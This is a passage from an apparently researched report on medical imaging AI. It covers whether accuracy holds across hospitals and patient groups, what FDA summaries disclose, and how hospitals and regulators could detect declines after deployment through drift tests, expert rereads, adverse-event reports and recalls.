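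Some of that variation comes from the products and their thresholds, and some from the patients. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* tested one product on 2,153 emergency CT scans and found a sensitivity of 84%. Sensitivity was 81% when doctors had ordered the scan because they suspected a bleed, and 94% when they suspected a blocked artery. If those figures held everywhere, a hospital where four-fifths of the bleeds came from scans ordered for a suspected bleed would measure a sensitivity of about 83%, while a hospital with the opposite mix would measure 91% with the same software and scanner.

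A more optimistic meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, found sensitivity and specificity of about 95% on both private and public collections of scans, and cites this as evidence that the algorithms generalise well. But similar averages across two groups of studies don't show how one algorithm's accuracy changes when it moves from a familiar hospital to a new one.

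Some models do stay accurate at other hospitals. *State of the art review of AI in renal imaging* describes a model that measures the kidneys and livers of patients with polycystic kidney disease. On 831 MRI scans from other centres, its organ outlines closely matched the reference outlines, with overlap scores of 0.92 to 0.96 out of 1, and it stayed this accurate across 40 scanners. Models that measure organs probably transfer more easily than models that diagnose disease, because the edge of a kidney is visible in the image and clues about which hospital took the scan don't help a model find it.

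A model can also rank patients well at a new hospital but have an unsuitable threshold there. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a trial in Brazil, reports an external test in which software had an AUC of 0.96 for pneumothorax. The software detected every case, but its specificity was 79%, so it flagged about one in five patients who didn't have the condition. A new threshold might reduce these false positives.

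Commercial products therefore seem to avoid the collapse in accuracy seen in the COVID-19 models, and many remain useful on images from other hospitals. These studies rarely compare the same product at familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, so it is still unknown whether commercial products transfer better than the algorithms in the 2022 review.

### What authorisation files reveal about transfer

Makers might have included the missing comparisons in their submissions to the FDA. The full submissions are confidential, so outside researchers have to work from the short summaries the agency publishes.

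*Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports an early count of 130 AI devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. Only 41 of their summaries gave the number of test sites. Four of those devices had been tested at one site and eight at two. The makers of 126 of the 130 devices tested them only retrospectively, using data collected before the device was in use.

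To show why this matters, Wu and colleagues also trained models at NIH, Stanford and a Boston hospital to detect pneumothorax. Accuracy dropped substantially when they tested each model at the other two sites. They attributed the drop to differences in the patients, but the hospitals' scanners and procedures presumably differed as well.

A later, larger count is not much more reassuring. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, examined 717 radiology devices with published documents, authorised up to June 2024. They found prospective testing for 33 devices (5%), clinical testing for 208 (29%) and tests that included a human user for 56 (8%). Only six devices had all three. Many of the 717 process or manage images rather than look for disease, so the figures for detection software alone could be higher.

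*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers 903 AI devices, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Of the 903 devices, 56% had a reported clinical performance study, 24% had summaries stating that there was no such study, and the rest were unclear. The gap between 29% and 56% is too wide to come from the choice of devices alone, so the two teams must have defined a clinical test differently.

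The number of test sites is more informative about transfer than either percentage, since neither measures it. We can learn a good deal about a device's accuracy at other hospitals from a retrospective test on stored images from 20 hospitals, and almost nothing from a prospective study at one. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries of 691 devices, 77% of them in radiology, and found the number of sites for 127 (18%). Among those 127, the median was four sites, and the middle half had between two and seven.

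The testing was probably more thorough than the public record shows. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that summaries vary in completeness and may leave out tests, and the FDA's reviewers may have seen unpublished results for each hospital. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who could link only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices to a registered trial, likewise note that a lack of published evidence doesn't necessarily mean that oversight was poor. But hospitals can't use unpublished evidence when choosing a product.

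### How a pooled result can hide a failing hospital

A summary may name several sites but give only one overall figure. For example, a maker might test its software on 200 patients with a disease at four hospitals and report only the combined accuracy.

| Hospital | Patients with the disease | Found by the software | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 94% |
| B | 60 | 56 | 93% |
| C | 40 | 37 | 93% |
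| D | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |

The software's overall sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%, but it misses two in five of the diseased patients at hospital D. A reviewer who saw only the bottom row would not notice this. Hospital D may be the only one of the four with a certain brand of scanner. It supplied just 20 of the diseased patients, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity, about 39% to 78%, is entirely below the overall 90%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

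Smaller failures are harder to detect. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points at a single hospital requires about 140 patients with the disease there. According to Lin and colleagues, the median test had 300 participants. If they were spread evenly over four hospitals, each would have 75, of whom perhaps half would have the disease.

Pooling test data from several hospitals can also make software look more accurate than it is at any one of them, as it did for the model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images. A maker can avoid this by including both diseased and healthy patients from every hospital and calculating accuracy separately for each hospital.

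### Results for each site

*TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating medical AI, recommends reporting results for each site as well as a pooled average. The FDA could require the same in its public summaries. For each hospital, a summary would give the number of patients with and without the disease, the scanners used, the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold set in the shipped product, and whether the hospital had supplied any training data. Makers already hold most of this information, so the extra cost would be small for tests at several sites.

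Four hospitals would still be too few to show how often a product fails. Suppose software performs badly at one hospital in ten. A maker that picked four hospitals at random would miss all the bad ones about 66% of the time. It would need 29 hospitals to have a 95% chance of including at least one. But makers don't choose at random, and they are more likely to work with large teaching hospitals than with the small ones that are least able to check the software themselves.

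Collecting and labelling images from 29 hospitals before every authorisation would be expensive, particularly for a small company. The FDA could accept fewer hospitals at first and require the maker to add more after the product goes on sale. Reviewers would need to allow for chance, because among 29 hospitals one or two will probably fall outside a 95% range even if the software works equally well at all of them. A second test on new patients would usually show whether such a result was due to chance.

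With results like these for a few dozen products, regulators could judge how much local testing to require. If a type of software were nearly as accurate at every hospital, as the kidney model was, a short check at installation might be enough. If accuracy fell seriously at one hospital in ten, the FDA would have good reason to make a local accuracy test a condition of use.

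## Does accuracy hold for every group of patients?

Software could be equally accurate at every hospital and still miss more disease in women than in men. An average over all patients can hide poor accuracy in one group, just as an average over several hospitals can hide poor accuracy at one of them. Accuracy is often harder to check by group than by hospital, because test data usually record which hospital an image came from but may not include the patient's race or income.

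### How the differences arise

The simplest cause is a shortage of training images from a group, which gives the model few examples of how disease looks in those patients. The training data can also leave out whole regions. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites a review of articles from 2015 to 2019, which found that the data for imaging models came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, and that 34 US states supplied none.

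Labels can also be wrong more often for one group. The large public collections of chest X-rays take their labels from radiologists' reports. If doctors overlook disease more often in poor patients, some ill patients are labeled "healthy", and the model learns to repeat the mistake.

Sometimes accuracy is lower for a group of patients because the disease is harder to see in their images. Fractures are fainter in the thin bones of many older people, and dense breast tissue can hide a tumour. More training data will help only up to a point, because these images contain less information about the disease.

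A model can also use a patient's trait, such as age, as a shortcut, much as it can use the marks of a particular hospital. If most patients with an enlarged heart in the training data are old, a model that picks up signs of age may give every young patient a lower score for the condition, including the few who have it.

### Missed disease in under-served groups

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) started most of the current argument. The researchers trained the same kind of neural network on X-rays from three US hospitals, separately and combined, and looked at its "no finding" output, which means that it detected no disease. They applied the same threshold to every group of patients and measured each group's underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients whom the model labelled healthy.

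| Source of images | Images | Sex with the higher underdiagnosis rate | Age group with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 371,858 | Women | Under 20 |
| Stanford Hospital | 223,648 | Women | 20 to 40 |
| NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | Men | Over 80 |
| All three | 707,626 | Women | Under 20 |

Only the Boston data included race and insurance. The model underdiagnosed Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) more often than other patients in that data. Patients who belonged to two underdiagnosed groups often had even higher rates. For example, Hispanic women were underdiagnosed more often than white women. The NIH results differ from the others, but that hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and the rate for patients over 80 is based on very few images.

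The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, since a model that was generally worse at reading these patients' images should make more errors of both kinds. They suspected that the model was amplifying a bias already present in doctors' reports. They asked regulators to check for such gaps before authorisation, particularly in triage software.

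### Race in the image

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which made it hard to see how a model could treat races differently. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms, and it stayed high on images from other hospitals.

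The researchers tried to find out how the models did it, and mostly failed. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and breast density with age gave 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only about 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which carry information about bone density, made little difference. In most cases one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole, so a developer can't solve the problem by cropping out one part of the image.

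None of this proves that software for detecting disease uses race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, point out that the usual test keeps a disease model's internal features, replaces its final layer and trains the new layer to predict race. If the new layer succeeds, the features contain information about race, but the original final layer may have given it no weight. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes a better test, which is to vary how strongly a model encodes a trait such as race and see whether the performance gap between groups changes too.

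### The model or the test data?

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022), Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker objected that the 2021 study could not distinguish a biased model from biased data. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so any bias in the labels was in both. Glocker worked part-time for two medical imaging companies.

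Suppose 100 Black patients have a disease and their doctors' reports missed 20 of them. An accurate model flags all 100, but a test that treats the reports as correct counts 20 of those flags as false alarms. A model that has learned to repeat the doctors' errors flags only the other 80 and gets a perfect score, so the test makes the biased model look fairer than the accurate one.

The groups differed in age and illness as well as race and sex. At Stanford, 7% to 9% of the images of women over 40 were labeled "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for younger women. A single threshold will produce different error rates in groups that differ this much.

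Glocker and colleagues tested this explanation by resampling the test images so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease prevalence. The table gives their results for the model trained and tested on Boston images.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill but called healthy, original test set | 25% | 19% |
| Ill but called healthy, matched test set | 21% | 20% |
| Sensitivity for fluid around the lungs, original test set | 79% | 84% |
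| Sensitivity for fluid around the lungs, matched test set | 80% | 85% |

Matching removed most of the first gap and none of the second. So the critics were right that the make-up of the test set matters a great deal, but it doesn't explain everything. A gap that it does explain can still harm patients, because the original test set reflects the patients the hospital had, and in that set the model wrongly cleared more of the Black patients who were ill.

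*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the question so far, suggests that differences in accuracy between groups usually come from the threshold. The researchers built 117 chest X-ray models on nine image encoders, including recent foundation models, and compared results across racial groups within each of two hospitals. No model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. But 107 models had a significant difference in false alarms at one hospital, with a median difference of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital, 54 models had a significant difference, with a median of six per 100.

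The models ranked ill patients above healthy ones about equally well in each group, but some groups had higher scores overall. With one threshold for everyone, a group with lower scores gets fewer false alarms and more missed disease, the pattern the 2021 study interpreted as selective underdiagnosis. Pretraining the encoder on racially balanced data didn't remove the difference. Because the labels still came from reports, similar AUCs don't rule out a bias that the labels share with the model. Some groups were also so small that a modest difference in ranking could have gone undetected.

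If the threshold is the problem, a separate threshold for each group could fix it, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list drawbacks. The software would need to know each patient's race, which people report inconsistently, and the number of thresholds multiplies when race, sex and age are combined. In the US, using race as an input also brings the software under the anti-discrimination duty that hospitals have had since 2025. It is less awkward to set thresholds by a technical feature of the image. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Lotter reduced a racial gap by using separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back.

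### Corrections that work at one site and fail at another

Developers can also try to correct the model during training, by giving more weight to rare groups or penalising the model for keeping information about a trait. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. They then tested the models on five other collections, from the US, Spain and Vietnam.

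Without correction, error rates differed by as much as 30 percentage points between young and old adults. Models that encoded more about a trait tended to have larger gaps, which is consistent with their using the trait as a shortcut, although this is only a correlation. At the home hospital, several correction methods nearly closed the gaps with little loss of AUC.

The benefit was unreliable at other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of task and trait studied, the models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the link was weak. For example, one model with no correction wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at the same rate at Stanford, where it was trained. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men.

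Developers seldom have data from every future customer, so Yang and colleagues asked which version of a model developers should choose using only their own data. On average, choosing the version that encoded the least about the patient trait led to smaller gaps between patient groups elsewhere than choosing the version with the smallest gap in the developers' own data.

A regulator therefore can't assume that a fairness result from the maker's own test sites will hold at other hospitals. Retesting each group at each hospital is difficult because a hospital with 50 bleeds in its whole test set has very few in any one group.

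### Foundation models

The evidence so far is discouraging for foundation models that learn from pairs of images and reports, even though training without a separate label for each disease might spare them some of the bias in labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared one such model, CheXzero, with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. For three findings, the model's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.94, about as good as the radiologists or better, but its sensitivity differed more between groups than theirs did.

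The same researchers tested CheXzero on 48 findings in a Spanish collection of chest X-rays. Sensitivity differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings. The gap between young adults and people over 80 was more than 20 points for 45 findings. The age gaps are alarming, but some findings had little more than 100 cases across all ages, so the results for young adults could depend on a few patients. CheXzero is also an old model and not a product.

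Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about a different model in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, using 127,118 Stanford X-rays. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 review, summarises their results with a score equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Compared with the average across groups, the model's score was about 7% to 8% lower for women when identifying X-rays with "no finding", and 11% to 12% lower for Black patients when detecting fluid around the lungs.

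### Evidence on products for sale

Almost all of this research concerns models that are not sold commercially. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 published validation studies of 252 radiology products. Of these studies, 392 reported the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77, covering 52 products, also reported the software's accuracy for the same groups. Only eight studies reported both for race or ethnicity.

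Newer studies were not clearly more likely to report accuracy by group. The odds rose by an estimated 4% a year, with a confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise, so a slow improvement is possible. Studies that the manufacturer had paid for were no more or less likely to do so than other studies.

Public FDA summaries now report accuracy by patient group more often, but the share was very low to begin with. Lin and colleagues found such results for 11 of the 437 devices cleared before 2021 (2.5%) and 49 of the 254 cleared from 2021 to July 2023 (19.3%). Only 17 devices across both periods had results by race or ethnicity. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any product approved in Japan.

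**How much an average can hide.** Walston and colleagues calculated the lowest accuracy a group could have, given the overall figure:

lowest possible sensitivity in the group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ group's share of cases

Their example is Lunit's chest X-ray product, which had an average sensitivity of 84% in published studies where women made up 47% of patients on average. At that rate, the software would miss 16 of 100 people with the disease, 47 of them women. If all 16 were women, it would find the disease in 31 of the 47 women, a sensitivity of 66%, compared with 100% for men.

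Women made up 47% of everyone in the studies, but the formula should use their share of the diseased patients, because healthy patients don't affect sensitivity. If women were only 30% of the diseased patients, the lowest possible sensitivity for women would be 47%. For a group that made up 14% of the diseased patients, it would be zero. These are limits, not estimates, and nothing suggests that Lunit's product is anywhere near them. But they show how little a buyer can infer about a small group from an overall score.

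**How many patients a proper test needs.** The second calculation concerns tuberculosis. Suppose the software's sensitivity is about 90% and a tester wants to know it to within 5 percentage points for each sex. The usual approximation gives the number of cases:

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

The slightly more exact formula that Walston and colleagues used gives about 140, the same number a single hospital would need. If 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis, the tester needs about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. One study in Lesotho and South Africa had that prevalence but included 1,232 patients in total. By this kind of estimate, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets in the review were too small.

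Even testing 1,400 patients of each sex would reveal only a large gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 85%, the tester would need roughly 680 cases of each sex, or 6,800 patients of each. Makers can enrich their test sets with cases, so they need the 140 or 680 cases per group but not the thousands of healthy people. Finding that many cases is feasible for men and women, but much harder for a small ethnic group with a rare disease.

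### What a regulator could require

Suppose software that detects hip fractures has the same specificity at all ages, but finds 92% of the fractures in patients under 70 and 82% in older patients, whose bones are thinner. A regulator could respond in four ways.

The regulator could require the maker to **report results for each group**. This takes little extra work if the test set is large enough, and a doctor who knows about the 82% can look harder at older patients' X-rays. But publishing the results doesn't make the AI more accurate, and among many groups, as among many hospitals, a few will look unusual by chance.

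The regulator could set **a minimum for every group**, say 85% sensitivity. The software would fail because it finds fewer than 85% of the fractures in older patients. The maker might improve the model, or lower the threshold for flagging a fracture until the software met the minimum, which would cause more false alarms for everyone. For small groups, as with updates under a change control plan, requiring the whole confidence interval to be above the minimum could keep out a good product because there were too few cases to test it on.

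It could **restrict the label** to patients under 70. Hospitals know their patients' ages, so they could follow such a rule. But older patients would lose the software, even if it helped doctors find more of their fractures. A label that excluded an ethnic group would be far harder to apply or defend.

The regulator could also demand **equal error rates**. The maker can meet this demand without helping anyone, by making the software worse for younger patients. If the software found only 82% of fractures in younger patients, as it does in older ones, it would miss another 100 in every 1,000 younger patients with a fracture and would still miss the same fractures in older patients. Yang and colleagues (2024) warn of this "leveling down". They also found that models with more equal error rates tended to have larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched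 actual outcomes.

Part of that conflict is mathematical. If a disease is more common in one group and the software has the same sensitivity and specificity in both, a larger share of that group's flags will be correct, just as in a clinic where the disease is more common. Unless the software is perfect, no threshold can then give both groups the same error rates and the same chance that a flag is correct.

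Setting a minimum accuracy for each of the larger groups and publishing results for the rest seems the best of these options. It protects patients from software that is poor in absolute terms and gives the maker no reason to reduce accuracy for groups where the software already works well. The minimum should reflect how well doctors do with the same patients. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) found that medical AI was more accurate than practitioners overall (81.7% against 77.8%), but not for patients outside the city or country where developers had built it (74.1% against 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance).

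### What the FDA expects

In its draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA asks makers for evidence on whether a device benefits "all relevant demographic groups" similarly, giving race, ethnicity, sex and age as examples. The examples don't include income. Like the EU's AI Act, the guidance sets no limit on how much results may differ between groups.

The FDA issued the draft two weeks before the Trump administration took office. Later that month, the White House ordered the repeal of AI policies it saw as barriers to innovation, including an earlier order with transparency requirements for AI companies. Lin and colleagues saw no immediate effect on medical devices. In *AI as health care* (2026), the law firm Hogan Lovells still described makers as "increasingly expected" to validate their products across representative populations.

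The FDA has not visibly changed its written position on demographic data in AI submissions, but that position is still a draft, and the final version could weaken or drop it. Even a final version would only be a recommendation. The agency could oblige makers to test each group by writing the requirement into the special controls for a type of device.

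## Can a decline after deployment be detected in time?

Nearly every proposal to relax review before sale comes with a promise to monitor the product afterwards. Harrison.ai made that promise in its petition, and the FDA is considering a similar trade for generative AI. Monitoring protects patients only if someone notices that the software has got worse before it harms many of them.

### Why a decline is hard to see

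Software can become less accurate without any outward sign, which Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, call a "silent failure". To notice it, someone has to compare the software's answers with the correct ones, but *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that these are often delayed, costly or unavailable. If the software and the radiologist both miss a cancer on a mammogram, the patient may learn of it only when she finds a lump or returns for her next screening a year or more later, and some missed findings are never discovered.

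A delayed reference test can also make a model look less accurate than it is. One of the models on the PACS-AI platform, CathEF, uses X-ray videos of the heart's arteries to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Kadoury and colleagues describe a test on 207 patients at two Canadian centres that used a heart ultrasound within seven days as the reference standard. The model looked less accurate when the ultrasound came more than two days later. These patients had a suspected or actual heart attack, and their hearts may have changed in the meantime, so some estimates that looked wrong may have been correct when the model made them.

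Serious errors are also rare, so even a large fall in accuracy adds only a few at any one hospital. The radiologist's report is the most convenient substitute for the correct diagnosis, but the radiologist has often seen the software's answer before writing the report.

### What each monitoring method misses

Measuring an AI's errors directly requires the correct answer for each case. Hospitals can look for changes in the data without those answers, but the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) explains that such changes may not affect accuracy. Hospitals can choose from four main methods, and only the last measures errors against independently established answers.

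**Comparing new images with a baseline.** A computer compresses each image into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. A statistical test then measures how far last month's lists are, as a group, from those of an earlier set. To check whether chance could explain the distance, the test pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times and counts how often the distance is at least as large. This works on the day the images arrive, but it can't detect a change in what the images mean, like the one immunotherapy brought.

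The easiest way to check for a decline is to track how often the software flags a scan, because the hospital only has to count. But the count can stay the same while the software gets worse. Suppose software reads 1,000 head CTs a month, 100 of which show a bleed. It finds 90 of the bleeds and raises 45 false alarms, so it flags 135 scans. After a scanner upgrade, it finds only 70 bleeds and raises 65 false alarms, so it still flags 135. The count can also change when nothing is wrong, for example if more patients with head injuries come in.

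The American College of Radiology's registry tracks how often the software agrees with radiologists, but this method misses errors that both make. Suppose the software misses 10 bleeds a month and radiologists catch nine of them. Later the software misses 20 a month, but radiologists catch only 12 because they have come to trust it. Recorded disagreements over missed bleeds rise from nine to 12 a month, while bleeds that both miss rise from one to eight.

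The most reliable way to detect a decline is to check the software's results against those of experts who reread a sample of the scans without seeing its output. This is expensive, however, and finds few missed cases. If one in 1,000 of the scans that both the software and the radiologist cleared shows a bleed, an expert who rereads 500 of them has a 61% chance of finding none.

The sample also has to match the hospital's current mix of patients. Suppose the software is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and experts check 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once the mix of patients. They will measure an error rate of about 9%. If the mix later reverses, the true rate will be about 19%, but experts who still check 90 men and 10 women will measure about 9%.

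### Chest X-rays through the arrival of COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these methods on a real change in patients. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Ontario, and a model that looks for 14 findings. When COVID-19 arrived there in March 2020, it brought a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage, and people with other illnesses stayed away from hospital.

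The model's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, barely changed during the first wave, so it was a poor indicator that the patients had changed. A test that combined the appearance of the images with the model's outputs detected the change, though with a delay.

The model may have remained as good at finding the 14 conditions, since COVID-19 was not one of them, so the AUC did not necessarily miss a decline. But an average AUC is a crude measure because it ignores the threshold and can obscure a decline in one finding when the other 13 stay the same. In further experiments, the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients. When they added more patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for single findings changed more but were very noisy.

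The study's reference labels came from a program that extracted findings from radiologists' reports. Kore and colleagues warn that such labels can also drift. For example, earlier research found that doctors write more negatively about obese patients, which could cause errors by a language model that reads their notes. If a hospital started to see more obese patients, the labels might become less accurate at the same time as the image-reading software.

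The artificial changes also showed how many images these methods need. With 500 X-rays in each set, the combined test never detected a shift towards male patients, even when extra men made up half of the new set. With 4,000, it detected the shift only once extra men made up 40% of the set. A large radiology provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months. The test was also more sensitive to some age groups than others. It detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35, but only a 30% addition of patients over 65. The researchers couldn't explain this difference, and they worry that a monitor might protect some groups of patients better than others.

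COVID-19 was a favourable case for drift detection because the change was large. Radiologists could see it, and every hospital knew about the pandemic before the test raised an alarm. A new scanner setting or a gradual change in referrals would be harder to detect, and nobody would expect it.

### Alarms that don't mean harm

A monitor sensitive enough to detect small changes will also detect many harmless ones. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with two public chest X-ray models in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered the numbers inside each model in a way that its final layer does not respond to, so every output stayed the same. A monitor that tracked those internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that tracked only the outputs raised none.

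The researchers then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the output monitor in 52%. The average change in the model's outputs best predicted the damage to its probability estimates, while the internal signals did no better than assuming average damage every time. But an internal signal best predicted loss in AUC, so no single monitor was best for every kind of harm.

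Both models performed below the minimum the researchers had set in advance, and the changes were simulated. Still, the six harmless tests are convincing, because the outputs could not have changed. A drift alarm is a good reason to check a sample of cases against the truth, but it isn't enough on its own to justify switching the software off. A hospital that gets an alarm most months and finds nothing wrong will probably stop checking.

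### How many cases it takes

Suppose a hospital does have the truth about each case and wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The usual approximation gives the number of diseased patients it needs:

[(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 69

The 1.645 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. With 69 patients, the hospital would expect the software to miss about seven, and would raise the alarm if it missed 12 or more. How long it takes to reach 69 patients depends on the disease.

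| | Bleeds on head CT | Cancers on screening mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scans with the disease | 10% | 0.6% |
| Scans needed for 69 cases | 690 | 11,500 |
| Scans a year at the hospital | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Time to collect the cases | About 6 weeks | About 14 months |
| Further wait for missed cases to surface | Days to weeks | A year or more |

So the hospital could detect the fall within a couple of months for bleeds, if experts reread enough scans to find the missed bleeds. For breast cancer it would take more than two years. By then the software would have missed about 13 more cancers than it should have at this one hospital, though the radiologists may have caught some of them. The number of flags would barely change, so it would not be a useful warning. If the software also flags 10% of healthy women, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% lowers the number of flags from about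 105 to 104 per 1,000 mammograms.

These figures are optimistic because they apply only if the hospital knows the software's original sensitivity exactly. If it had to measure that too, it would need about 157 cancers from before the fall and 157 from after it. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, would take about 250 cancers, or 42,000 mammograms. A hospital that ran a separate test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm each year. Methods that allow for repeated checks need more cases to detect the same fall.

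As with a local test, the hospital has to set its limit for acceptable decline before it sees the results. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* builds that limit into the monitoring test.

### What pooling gains and hides

Ten hospitals like this one would together perform 11,500 screening mammograms in about six weeks instead of 14 months. If an update had made the software worse everywhere, they would collect the cases much sooner but would still have to wait a year or more for the missed cancers to surface.

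Pooling works badly if the software has declined at only one of the ten hospitals. If sensitivity there falls from 90% to 80%, the pooled figure falls from 90% to 89%. To detect such a small change with the same test, the group would need about 5,700 cancers, which would take more than nine years to collect. The hospital with the problem could detect it much sooner from its own cases.

A shared registry should therefore keep each hospital's results separate as well as combining them. If ten hospitals are all fine, testing them separately has a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm in each round. But a registry can also regroup cases by scanner model or software version. If five hospitals have bought the same new scanner, their combined cases could reveal a problem that none of them could detect alone.

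### Adverse-event reports

The FDA's main official source on harm from devices is the MAUDE database. Manufacturers must report to it deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports from 2010 to 2023 and linked 943 of them to a set of 823 AI devices.

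Two products, one that identifies microbes in laboratory samples and one that measures blood glucose, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Neither reads medical images. (In Babic and colleagues' table, the four device types with the most reports make up 82% of the total, which contradicts their statement that fewer than five devices account for over 98%.) The table includes two reports about triage software for scans and none under the Harrison.ai petition's codes for CADe and CADx.

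The reports are incomplete. None gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional. The classifications are unreliable too. Two reports were filed as deaths, but according to the text of both, the device was not to blame. Another report involved HeartFlow, which analyses heart scans. A patient received a false negative in 2019, later developed serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The company traced the error to one of its analysts, not the software.

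The main problem with MAUDE is that it collects individual events, while a decline appears only across many patients. Better paperwork would not solve this. Suppose software gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 of them have it. The software is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, because an 80% chance allows for some healthy patients. The database also doesn't record how often hospitals use each product, so nobody can turn the number of reports into a rate.

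Babic and colleagues propose that makers report to the FDA every quarter if they have significantly updated the training data or if the conditions of use have changed. They also propose that makers check for unstable results and differences between groups of patients. This would be more useful than waiting for someone to report an injury, but makers can't report a change at a hospital if they don't know about the change.

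### Recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

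A recall in the first year probably reflects a fault present from the start, since scanners and patients have had little time to change. The study is therefore better evidence for careful testing before sale than for the ability to detect a later decline. The 43% also overstates how often products fail early, because it is a share of recalls, not devices, and some devices were recalled several times. Only 3.4% of devices were recalled within a year of clearance, and 8.2% within five years. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so the figures could omit declines that companies fixed with such updates.

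*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had a recall, after a median of 458 days. The researchers searched MAUDE and the public safety notices of 18 European countries for earlier signs of trouble with the 43 devices and found none for 22 of them. The recall rate was 2% for standalone software and 12% for devices that combine software with hardware, so many of the recalls may have had little to do with an AI model's accuracy.

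### What the FDA and the EU ask for

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) covered which measures people use, where their data come from, what triggers a closer check and how they respond to a decline. The agency also asked about obstacles and incentives. It was most interested in methods that hospitals already use on a large scale, and stressed that it was not proposing a policy change. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

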